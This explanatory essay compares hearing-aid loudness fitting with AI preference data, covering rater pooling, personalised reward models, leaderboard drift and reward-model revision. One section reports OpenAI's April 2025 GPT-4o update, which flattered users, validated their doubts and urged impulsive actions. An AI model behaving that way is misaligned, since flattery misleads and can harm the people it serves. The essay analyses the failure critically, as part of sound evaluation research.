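Hearing-aid fitting starts from an average and then adjusts to the person. An audiologist measures the client's hearing thresholds with pure tones, and a prescription rule converts them into the amplification needed at each frequency. *Toward an Individual Binaural Loudness Model for Hearing Aid Fitting and Development* (Pieper, Mauermann and colleagues, 2021) reports that "too loud" is the most common description of fitting problems. One widely used rule, NAL-NL1, prescribed too much amplification for many people, even though its designers had used models of loudness to avoid this. Its successor, NAL-NL2, prescribes less. The audiologist can then adjust the amplification further for each client.

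A more individual method measures loudness directly. The client hears sounds that each cover a small range of frequencies and rates each one from "not heard" to "extremely loud". The audiologist then sets the amplification so that each sound seems as loud to the client as it does to an average person with normal hearing. Zimmer, Hartog and colleagues write in *Loudness and lateralization of binaural broadband noise* that this takes about 30 minutes for six frequencies in each ear, which is too long for routine practice.

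For people with similar hearing loss in both ears, the extra measurement may add little. Zimmer and colleagues cite a study that compared the full measurement with a shortcut based on thresholds and average loudness curves. The amplification settings from the two methods differed by about 0 dB at the median, with an interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the differences) of 7.8 dB. When the researchers repeated the full measurement, the interquartile range was 7.5 dB. The shortcut therefore agreed with the full measurement about as well as a repeat of the full measurement did.

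Even a good narrow-band fit can fail outside the clinic. Everyday sounds are mostly broadband, covering a wide range of frequencies, and they reach both ears. Zimmer and colleagues describe studies in which some listeners, after narrow-band correction, heard broadband noise in both ears as louder than people with normal hearing do. Neither the audiogram nor the narrow-band loudness ratings predicted which listeners would. Older studies that used loudness matching often found no such effect, so critics suspected that the rating scale had produced it. But a later study found large individual differences with both methods.

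More narrow-band testing would not solve this problem, because loudness adds up across frequencies and across the two ears, and people differ in how much it adds up. In a study of eight people with hearing loss and eight without, Pieper and colleagues needed extra parameters to describe how each person combines loudness across the two ears and responds to bandwidth. A test with broadband noise in both ears measures the combined effect directly, and in the experiment by Zimmer and colleagues it took only 22 to 25 sounds. An individual fit therefore requires the right kind of measurement as well as enough of it. A chatbot that learns someone's tastes from casual questions could similarly misjudge what they want when they are ill.

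### Partial pooling

With only a few ratings per person, an individual fit can mistake chance variation for a personal preference. Partial pooling reduces this risk by combining the person's own result with everybody's average:

estimate = w × the rater's own result + (1 − w) × the average for all raters

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Here τ² is the variance between raters, σ² is the variance of individual ratings and n is the number of ratings this person has given. The weight w rises towards 1 as the person gives more ratings.

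Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applied this method to PRISM, where people scored answers from 0 to 100. The method converts a reward model's output to each rater's scale using two numbers, an offset for how generous the rater is and a slope for how strongly the rater's scores respond to differences in quality. For the offset, τ² is 115.7 and σ is 23.5. If a rater's scores are 20 points above average, w is 0.56 after six ratings, so 11 of the 20 points count as a lasting trait. After 20 ratings, w is 0.81 and 16 points count.

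The same formula shows why one hearing test is so informative. If thresholds vary by 4.6 dB between people and 2 dB between tests of the same person, w is 0.84 after one test. A PRISM rater would need about 25 ratings to reach the same weight.

Across 1,394 raters, partial pooling reduced the typical prediction error from 25.5 points to 23.3, while separate fits without pooling reduced it to 23.7. Raj found that the average for all raters was better until a person had given five ratings. Even with all the data, partial pooling made predictions worse for 28.1 per cent of raters. It also pulls estimates for people with few ratings furthest towards the average, so it can hide the views of underrepresented groups if their members rate less often.

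Raj also checked whether group membership could replace these individual corrections. Of six characteristics, including age, education and politics, only gender had a statistically reliable link with the offset or the slope, and it explained less than 2 per cent of the variation in offsets. A person's age may affect which answers they like, as the HUMAINE rankings suggest, but it is a poor predictor of whether they score strictly or generously.

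Partial pooling of this kind corrects a person's scores but doesn't change how their answers rank, because adding the same amount to all the scores, or multiplying them all by a positive number, keeps them in the same order. Predictions of which of two answers a person preferred were 68.3 per cent accurate with or without the individual corrections.

### Do personalised reward models work?

A personalised reward model is meant to predict when two people will choose different answers. A common design represents each answer as a long list of numbers and learns how much weight each person gives to the features these numbers represent. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) split the weights into a shared part and a personal part, so they could remove the personal part and measure the difference that made.

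Personalising the model made almost no difference to its accuracy on data from 200 raters in Community Alignment, who had typically made 225 comparisons each. The model predicted about 67 per cent of new choices correctly, compared with 64 per cent for an existing reward model, but removing the personal part changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. Personal weights did not help even for the 37 people with at least 250 comparisons, and they reduced accuracy by 1.2 points for new users with only five. The researchers found no reliable benefit on PRISM either.

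Eldagla and colleagues also tested whether their method could detect personal preferences. On simulated people with opposing tastes, a person's own weights predicted 91 per cent of choices, compared with 52 per cent for one set of weights for everybody. When they planted opposing preferences in PRISM's data, accuracy rose from 54 to 83 per cent. A strong, simple difference in taste would therefore probably have shown up. But they planted these preferences in the numbers that the model takes as input, which came from a reward model that gives everyone the same score. Real tastes may depend on things those numbers do not capture. They accept that weaker or differently encoded preferences may exist.

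Claims that personalised methods give better results need checking against real people. Eldagla and colleagues reran LoRe, an earlier method, and found it 3.2 points less accurate than the existing reward model. They report that a software bug affected LoRe's original, higher figures. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) tests newer methods on three widely used benchmarks, but these construct or simulate their users' preferences. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), reward models trained to judge personalised answers correlated with human ratings at only about 0.3. Raj, however, cites 75.9 per cent accuracy for the best reward model on a benchmark of individual preferences.

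In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) estimate that the potential gains from personalization are substantial. They used about 115,000 votes on Arena to estimate how widely people's tastes vary, for example in length, tables and accuracy. They then simulated 1,000 users and had a system choose an answer for each from ten models. When the system knew only the prompt, its choice beat the best single model's answer 54 per cent of the time. When it also knew the user's tastes, its choice won 65 per cent of the time. Learning those tastes from 40 choices closed 58 per cent of the gap in estimated value between the two cases.

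No real person judged the results, and the estimate of how much people differ may be too high. Fradkin and colleagues treated every vote as independent, so they could not separate lasting differences between people from changes in what one person wants. Someone who likes a table today and dislikes one tomorrow looks like two people with different tastes. If much of the estimated variation comes from such changes, past choices will predict what a person wants less well than the simulation suggests. This may be one reason Eldagla and colleagues, who tested predictions for real individuals, found so little benefit.

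### The case for and against personalisation

Gârbacea argues that developers should nevertheless aim for personalisation. If 60 per cent of people want direct answers and 40 per cent want caveats, a single model trained on the average will favour directness, while a personalised one could satisfy both groups. She calls this a Pareto improvement, meaning that some people gain and nobody loses. She also cites gains of 15 to 30 per cent on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised text.

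In practice, individual standards can make predictions less accurate, as they did for new users and for 28.1 per cent of Raj's raters. A developer can limit the harm by using the average until a person has supplied enough data. Users can also state their preferences. In another simulation, Fradkin and colleagues added a description of the user's tastes to the prompt, and the best single model's new answer beat its original one 68 per cent of the time. That assumes the description is accurate, and people may not know their own tastes that well.

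Personalisation could also encourage flattery, because a model that learns to please one person may learn to agree with them. Gârbacea accepts that personalisation could reinforce people's existing beliefs or exploit their emotional weaknesses. She replies that averaged models can narrow opinion too, citing research in which extensive use of language models increased the number of essays that stayed neutral on contested questions by nearly 70 per cent. This is a reason to worry about both approaches, but it doesn't show that personalisation would narrow opinion less. She proposes requiring personalised systems to keep showing people diverse views.

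The case for a common standard is clearer for accuracy. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 16 per cent of users gave no weight to whether an answer was accurate. This figure depends on an AI judge's accuracy scores and on the assumption that nobody prefers wrong answers. If such users exist, a system that matched their preferences perfectly would give no weight to accuracy either.

Privacy also favours less individual approaches. A published distribution needs no information about the user, and a group standard needs only the user's group. A personal reward model needs a record of the person's choices, and Gârbacea notes that a system could infer their politics, health or finances from that record. She wants people to be able to see, correct and delete what a system has learned about them, which is easier with a written list of preferences than with hundreds of numerical weights.

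Gârbacea therefore proposes "bounded personalization". Style, length, format and technical level could vary freely. Sensitive subjects and questions of value would need safeguards, including user control. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and protection of other people would stay the same for everyone. A common core also makes models easier to audit, because auditors who test one user's version also learn something about everyone else's.

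The boundary between style and safety will not always be clear. Length is usually a matter of style, but when a user who prefers short answers asks about a medicine, a short answer could leave out a dangerous interaction. Safety rules would then have to override the preference for brevity.

### When a single average is defensible

One average works well when the differences between people are small compared with the differences that matter in use. At 1,000 Hz, hearing thresholds have a standard deviation of 4.3 dB, about a ninth of the 40 dB needed to raise a tone from 20 to 60 phons. At 4 Hz, people differ about as much, but the same change in loudness takes only 6.7 dB. The average is therefore a good guide to how loud a 1,000 Hz tone will seem to most young listeners, but a poor guide for a very low-frequency tone.

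The average must also be something people could want. If one person matches a tone at 60 dB and another at 64 dB, 62 dB is a reasonable compromise. But if one grieving person wants a religious reply and another wants a secular one, a reply halfway between may comfort neither.

Some purposes require a common standard even when people differ a lot. A factory cannot have a different noise limit for each neighbour, and a chatbot's rules on helping someone build a weapon should not depend on the user's tastes. But a common standard does not have to be an average. A regulator can set a noise limit to protect the most sensitive tenth of listeners, and a developer can base a safety rule on expert advice or the law.

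An average is also easier to defend if people can correct it. Someone who finds the bass too weak can turn it up, and a hearing-aid user can go back to the audiologist. A chatbot user can ask for a shorter answer, but a student who has never heard of the Pell Grant won't know to ask about it if the chatbot leaves it out.

Loudness judgements meet these conditions more often than value judgements do, because healthy young ears work in similar ways and a compromise in decibels is still a usable sound level. Many ratings of AI outputs are more like loudness judgements than value judgements. Careful raters will mostly agree on whether a summary contradicts its source, so one pooled score is a sensible standard there, even if the same raters need several standards for how comforting a reply is.

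## Revising the standard and telling real change from apparent change

Whichever standard a developer publishes, a later round of ratings will probably give a different number. Suppose 65 per cent of raters preferred answer A to answer B last year and 55 per cent do now. People may have changed their minds, but three other causes can produce the same drop.

| Cause | Example from loudness | Example from ratings |
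|---|---|---|
| People change | Listeners lose sensitivity to low tones | Raters grow tired of flattery |
| The mix of people changes | A laboratory recruits older listeners | A leaderboard attracts more programmers |
| The method changes | The experimenter holds a different tone fixed | The developer starts to correct for length |
| The items change | A faulty loudspeaker adds overtones | A company updates the model behind a name |

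If a developer could ask the same raters the same question about the same answers in the same way, only a change in the people themselves would change the ratings. Real data are seldom matched that closely, so the developer has to rule out the other causes one at a time.

### Same opinions, different pool

Suppose raters come from two groups. In one group 80 per cent choose A, and in the other 30 per cent do. Last year the groups made up 70 and 30 per cent of the pool, so A's share of the choices was

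0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 30 = 65 per cent

This year each group makes up half the pool:

0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 30 = 55 per cent

A's lead over B in a Bradley–Terry fit falls from 0.62 to 0.20, though nobody has changed their mind. If the developer knows each rater's group, they can restore A's 65 per cent share of the votes by reweighting to the old mix. Each vote from the group that likes A then counts 1.4 times (70/50), and each vote from the other group 0.6 times (30/50).

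A change in the mix of raters can also hide a real change. Suppose the pool starts at 50/50, with A on 55 per cent. Support for A then falls by ten points in both groups, to 70 and 20 per cent, while the pool moves to 70/30. A's share is still 55 per cent (0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 20), so the leaderboard does not change.

The better figure in the first example, 65 or 55 per cent, depends on why the pool changed. If the product's users changed in the same way, 55 per cent describes the people who now use it. If the developer only switched recruitment companies, 65 per cent is the fairer comparison with last year. In both cases, the developer can do the calculation only for groups it recorded.

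### What changed in the loudness curves

Loudness researchers can usually set aside changes in the items, because a 100 Hz tone at 60 dB is the same sound today as in 1933. Given the evidence already described, changes in people's ears or in the listeners' ages are unlikely to have caused the large correction of 2003, so it was mostly a correction of method.

The small adjustments made in 2023 used no new loudness data, so they cannot reflect a change in listeners. Someone who compared the 1961 and 2003 curves without knowing their history might conclude that people had become much less sensitive to bass.

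### The noise meter's 1933 filter

Revising a standard does not automatically change the instruments built on it. Most noise measurements use A-weighting, a filter that reduces the contribution of low and very high frequencies to the measured level. At 100 Hz it subtracts about 19 dB. Engineers derived it from Fletcher and Munson's 40-phon contour, and it became part of the first American standard for sound level meters in 1936. They meant it for quiet sounds and had other filters for louder ones. Regulators now use A-weighting for traffic, aircraft and factory noise at almost any level, and it has stayed in use through every revision of the contours.

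The old filter happens to fit part of the new standard well. Salomons and Janssen (2011), in *Practical Ranges of Loudness Levels of Various Types of Environmental Noise*, found that below 1,000 Hz it closely follows ISO's 2003 contour for 60 phons. For example, ISO's 40-phon contour is 24.2 dB higher at 100 Hz than at 1,000 Hz, and its 80-phon contour is 12.5 dB higher, so the filter's 19 dB reduction at 100 Hz suits a level about halfway between.

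The 2003 revision also weakened a long-standing criticism of the A-weighting filter, that it understates the loudness of low-frequency sound. Salomons and Janssen show that this understatement is smaller when measured against the 2003 contours than against the 1987 contours. The 1987 contours exaggerated how loud low tones are, so part of the filter's apparent error was an error in the contours.

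A more serious problem is that the contours come from pure tones, while most noise is broadband. The ear sorts sound into frequency bands, called critical bands. Spreading the same energy more widely within one band leaves the loudness about the same, but spreading it over several bands makes the noise louder. The meter adds up the filtered energy, so its reading doesn't include this effect. In calculations by Salomons and Janssen, widening a noise from a third of an octave to five octaves raised its loudness level by 15 to 20 phons at the same A-weighted level, provided the noise was not dominated by bass.

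The loudest broadband noises considered were about 20 to 40 phons above the quietest narrow-band sounds with the same meter reading. Loudness roughly doubles with every 10 phons, so these noises were about 4 to 16 times as loud. These figures are for the extremes, and they were calculated with a standard method, not measured in new listening tests. Broadband noises with the same reading differed from one another by about 10 phons, which is more relevant to someone comparing two roads.

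Salomons and Janssen suggest adding penalties for features such as strong bass or a wide frequency range, rather than replacing the filter. Research on noise and health, including annoyance and disturbed sleep, states exposure in A-weighted levels, so a new filter would make it harder to compare new measurements with old ones. An instrument can thus stay in use after the data behind it are outdated, because so much other work depends on its readings. Updating the 1933 data would not have solved the larger problem, which is that even a perfect curve for pure tones would mislead on traffic noise. Reward models can have the same two problems, as this section later describes.

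### Raters who discover what they want

People's criteria can change within an hour. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues asked nine people experienced in building AI products to write checks for a model's output. The model had to pick up to three well-known names or things from each of 100 tweets. Participants graded some of its answers as good or bad, and a tool called EvalGen turned their criteria into automatic checks.

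Five of the nine participants changed their criteria as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. They added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad answer, and reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants at first rejected any answer that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing how much the answers varied, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. One of the two sometimes gave an answer a bad grade just to stay consistent with earlier grades, so consistent ratings may hide a change of mind.

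More practice might have settled the participants' criteria, but Shankar and colleagues doubt it, because the participants were adapting to this model's outputs. A new model could make their criteria shift again. The sample was small and the sessions short. The participants were also designing a test, whereas most raters apply instructions written by someone else.

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) later found similar behaviour in both experts and lay users, who revised their criteria after seeing outputs and tended to add ones about formatting and readability. The researchers ask whether this is real drift or overfitting, in which people tailor their criteria to the few examples they have seen. Unlike someone who has realised that readability matters, someone reacting to one badly formatted answer may not apply the new criterion everywhere. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026)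 describes Attune, a tool designed on the assumption that such discoveries are normal, which helps users build scoring rules from examples.

People also revise ratings when they learn how an answer worked out. Participants in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) frequently changed their first ratings after acting on a model's advice, especially ratings of accuracy and relevance. Someone who follows a model's directions to a closed restaurant has learned a fact about the answer, but their taste in answers may not have changed.

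### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

The largest body of evidence on change over months comes from Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard now called Arena. Its voters compare two anonymous answers and can choose one, call a tie or say that both are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examines 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions were fixed. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1 per cent, and for the same pair it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all fourteen pairs that had plenty of votes both early and late in the period, from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent overall.

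Chen and colleagues then tested other explanations by restricting the comparison.

| Possible explanation | Votes compared | Rise per month, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| (no restriction) | All votes on fixed pairs | 1.71 |
| Harder prompts | Easy English prompts with a single turn | 1.30 |
| Hidden changes to the models | Models whose answers kept a stable length | 1.16 |
| Changes to the voting page | Votes within periods between page changes | 1.03 |
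| Different voters | The same voter over at least a month | 1.90 |
| Different voters and models | The same voter on the same pair | 2.30 |

The rise remains under every restriction, though some shrink it considerably. The rows on voters are the strongest evidence that people changed, but a "voter" here is a network address, which several people may share. Newcomers' first recorded votes were also harsher the later they arrived, by 1.25 points a month, so the mix of people shifted toward stricter standards too.

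Harder questions may still be part of the explanation. The data contain no prompt text, only labels for features such as language and difficulty. For prompts that recurred often, the estimated rise was 1.61 points with a standard error of 0.96, which is too imprecise to show whether harder questions contributed.

A short-lived context effect is less likely, because seeing a stronger model in the previous comparison did not make a voter's next verdict harsher. Chen and colleagues think people's standards rose as AI in general improved. The models on Arena did get much better, and one drawn from the August 2024 comparisons would be expected to score about 78 per cent against one from May 2023. But they improved at an almost constant rate, so the votes are not enough to distinguish the effect of this improvement from that of anything else that grew steadily over those months. They are also not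 enough to tell whether voters demanded more of an answer or had become better at spotting faults.

Voters' choices between the two answers were more stable. In 2024 the stronger model won 66.5 per cent of the votes that picked a winner, and this share showed no trend over the year. In 2023 its share had fallen by as much as 9 points, but that drop was measured on few votes and a small set of early models. The study is therefore good evidence that people became harder to satisfy, but not that they came to prefer different answers.

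Harsher standards can change a ranking score even when voters who pick a winner still choose as before. Some calculations, including the ratings in this study, count "both are bad" as half a win for each model. Suppose the stronger model wins two thirds of the votes that pick a winner, and the share of such votes falls from 65 to 50 per cent as voters choose "both are bad" more often. The stronger model's overall result drops from 60.8 to 58.3 per cent, and its lead on the Elo scale, which many leaderboards use, shrinks from about 76 points to 58.

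### Thin evidence on changing preferences

To show that preferences have changed, a researcher must find more inconsistency than people ordinarily show. The ten people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* favoured the same answer again only 68 per cent of the time after three days. If another group agreed with its earlier choices 68 per cent of the time after a year, that wouldn't be evidence that its preferences had changed.

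*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) uses a better test. The researchers collected people's answers over several sessions, trained models to predict them, and checked how the models' errors changed over time. The error rate should stay about the same if a person is merely inconsistent, but rise steadily if the person's preferences are changing. In one group of participants, errors grew for three of the four sessions used for training, and the trend for the other session just missed statistical significance. This suggests that some people's preferences really change, but it does not show how common such change is among raters of chatbot answers.

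Developers cannot use most existing rating data to tell whether individual raters changed or the makeup of the pool did, much less whether stress or new tastes caused the change. Ghafouri and colleagues note that the same person rarely rates the same output twice in the widely used datasets. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk add that reliable rater identities are often missing, as is any history of what each rater had seen before. The direct remedy is to have a panel judge the same saved answers at intervals over several years.

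### Changes of voters, prompts and rules on leaderboards

Changes in mix, method and items are much easier to document, because organisations make them on purpose. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* has listed changes in method since July 2025, alongside hundreds of entries for new models. The table lists some of the larger changes.

| Date | Change | What could move the scores |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Arena limits repeated prompts, removing about 10 per cent of votes, and reweights comparisons | Method |
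| September 2025 | It removes voters with statistically odd voting patterns | Mix of people |
| March 2026 | On the video leaderboards, only the author of a prompt can vote | Mix of people |
| May 2026 | It counts votes from ordinary chats that it has turned into comparisons | Items and method |
| September and October 2026 | It redefines two scores for AI agents | Method |

Before the change in March 2026, members of a Discord community could vote on videos that others had requested. The person who wrote the prompt knows what it was meant to produce, but other voters may mostly judge how good the video looks. Arena had kept a separate score for prompt writers' votes, so it could have compared the two groups during the changeover.

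The change in May 2026 did several things at once. Arena had been turning 10 per cent of its one-model chats into comparisons between two random models. These brought longer and harder prompts, with more coding, so a model that was good at code could rise without improving. The new votes also had two biases. People favoured the answer on the left, and models from the same company as the earlier part of the conversation had an advantage. Arena corrected for both by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry formula. For position alone, the corrected formula is

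P(left answer chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b + c)))

where a and b are the scores of the left and right models and c is the advantage of being on the left. The computer estimates c together with the scores. This removes the average effect of position, but the added terms do not undo the shift in prompts.

Changing the ranking formula can reorder models without any new votes. LMSYS (2024), which then ran Arena, introduced a ranking that adjusted for the length and formatting of answers. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first place, and Llama 3.1 405B rose to third. Whether the adjusted ranking was better depends on whether voters had good reasons for liking long, well-formatted answers.

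The 2026 changes to the agent scores went further, because they altered what the scores measured. "Steerability" had covered only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, so a model that made no mistakes earned no credit. It now covers every turn that Arena can judge, but Arena kept the name, which makes old and new scores look more comparable than they are. Arena renamed "Bash Recovery" to "Bash Reliability" when it switched from measuring how fast an agent recovers from command-line errors to measuring how often the agent makes them. It said it would recalculate past scores for both under the new definitions, which would give readers a consistent series for each.

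Voters sometimes judge a different model from the one they think they are judging. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick on Arena that it had customised to appeal to human voters. Arena responded that Meta should have made this clearer (Willison, 2025), then added the publicly available version and tightened its rules. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, an Arena policy dated April 2026, requires a company that releases a model early on the site to confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. If a model gathered its votes before release, its score stays "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive.

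Removing models can cause drift too, because a model's pooled score depends on which other models it is compared with. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) called for transparent criteria for removal and a fairer choice of which models to show. Arena now publishes a list of retired models and some of its reasons for retiring them. It also states that reweighting keeps its scores unbiased however often it shows each model. Reweighting can correct for an uneven number of votes, but it provides no data on how today's voters would judge a retired model.

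### Reward models that meet new outputs

A reward model can go out of date even when its raters and their opinions stay the same. Suppose people's score for an answer rises by 1 point per 100 words, reaching 4 at 400 words, and then falls at the same rate. A developer collects ratings when the language model writes 100 to 300 words, and the reward model learns to give 1 point per 100 words. This matches people's scores exactly in that range. Training then pushes the language model towards longer answers, and the reward model gives an 800-word answer 8 points where people would give it 0.

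Using a reward model on outputs unlike those it was trained on is like using a pure-tone curve on traffic noise. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) analyses the general case. If a reward model cannot match human judgement exactly, training finds the best approximation for the outputs in its training data. As the language model changes, its outputs change too, and a different approximation would be best. Training the language model may then fail to produce the best one possible, even with unlimited ratings of the original outputs.

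Collecting more ratings of old outputs therefore doesn't solve the problem. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes methods that update the reward model and the language model together, so that the scores adapt to the new outputs. Its own method uses signals from training rather than new human ratings. This may delay the problem, but in the example above, people still have to rate the 800-word answers.

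### ChatGPT's flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI changed which signals it pooled when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several weighted reward signals. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

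Changing the weights can reverse a result. In an invented example, a candid answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the main signal but 3 points lower on the thumbs signal. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the candid answer leads by 0.6 points (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3). With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. The model's behaviour can therefore change without any rater or user changing their mind, because users who click a button now have more influence on the pooled score.

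OpenAI's checks before release did not detect the problem. The model did well on the standard evaluations, but OpenAI did not measure sycophancy in any of the evaluations it used to approve releases. The small group of users who tried the update in a trial seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of signal it had just added to training, so the trial was a poor check on that signal's bias. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the trial users had responded well.

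This account is OpenAI's own early assessment. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI did not publish the weights or report how much each change contributed to the sycophancy, so the thumbs signal's share is uncertain. It also says that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations can make sycophancy worse in some cases. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the error to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI has since promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when user trials look good, and to describe even subtle updates publicly.

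### A procedure for revision

A developer who plans for revision from the start can separate most of these causes later:

1. **Save anchor items.** Keep a fixed set of prompts with their answers, and have raters judge them in every round without knowing which items they are. Include good, bad and closely matched answers, and keep the set out of training.
2. **Overlap the pools.** Before replacing one group of raters with another, have both judge the anchor items for a while. Keep some of the same people from round to round.
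3. **Overlap the methods.** Run the old and new voting pages side by side with randomly assigned raters, and apply the old and new formulas to the same votes.
4. **Keep a dated record.** Write down every change to the raters, instructions, prompts, filters, formulas and model versions, with the reason. Keep the original votes so that anyone can recalculate the scores.
5. **Set a rule for re-measuring.** Decide in advance what will trigger a new round of human ratings.

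Arena's votes show how well anchors can work. Chen and colleagues tracked the eighteen fixed models that had enough votes to follow separately, and "both are bad" votes rose significantly for seventeen of them. For each model, they estimated each month's general shift from pairs that did not include it. Subtracting that shift reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Saved answers would be a stricter anchor than fixed models, because a fixed model still receives new prompts and writes new answers.

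Anchors show that something about the judging has changed, and the overlaps help to show what. Suppose the earlier answer A, which 65 per cent preferred when the pool was 70/30, is an anchor item, and its share has fallen to 52 per cent now that the pool is 50/50. Reweighting to the old mix gives 62 per cent, so the mix explains 10 of the 13 lost points. If a side-by-side test shows that the new voting page lowers A's share by another 2 points, only 1 point is left that might be a change of mind. A change that small is hard to detect. The developer would need about 2,000 votes in each round for even a 3-point change to reach two standard errors, and somewhat more after reweighting.

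The dated record should give reasons as well as rules. In July 2026, Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards, but its changelog entry does not explain why. The 2025 survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* recommends storing the rubrics, prompts, thresholds and methods of combination with each version of a reward model.

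Anchors work for AI judges too, and they are cheaper to use there. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) considers a company that uses an AI judge to monitor its product. When scores fall, either the product has become worse or the judge has changed. Li's method has the current judge regularly re-score a fixed set of items that people have labelled. Changes in the product cannot affect those items, so a growing gap between the judge's scores and the human labels means that the judge has changed. When Li swapped in a different version of the judge, the method detected the change in all 60 runs. After a switch to stricter scoring instructions, it correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs.

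Li also shows that a rule for re-measuring can produce many false alarms if it ignores the effect of repeated testing. A common practice is to test for drift each time a new score arrives, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm at each test. In Li's data, this raised a false alarm in 75 per cent of the runs in which nothing had changed. Twenty-seven independent tests at that risk would give the same rate, since 1 − 0.95²⁷ is about 0.75. A developer who wants to watch the anchors continuously needs a test designed for repeated looks, such as Li's, or a small number of checks fixed in advance.

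It would be sensible to collect new human ratings when the anchors move by more than a set amount, when the raters or the method change, or when the model's outputs no longer resemble the ones people rated. A reward model's scores can give early warning of the last problem, for instance when unusually high scores become common but independent checks do not improve. There should also be a maximum interval between rounds of ratings, because outputs and tastes could change in ways these triggers miss. A scheduled review cannot replace new measurements, as ISO showed when it renewed the faulty contours in 1987.

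The developer need not remove all the drift from the new ratings. If people now expect more of a chatbot, a score adjusted to 2023 standards will overstate how satisfied they are. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend publishing one score on the fixed standard, to show whether the model has improved, and another on the current standard, to show whether it still satisfies its users.
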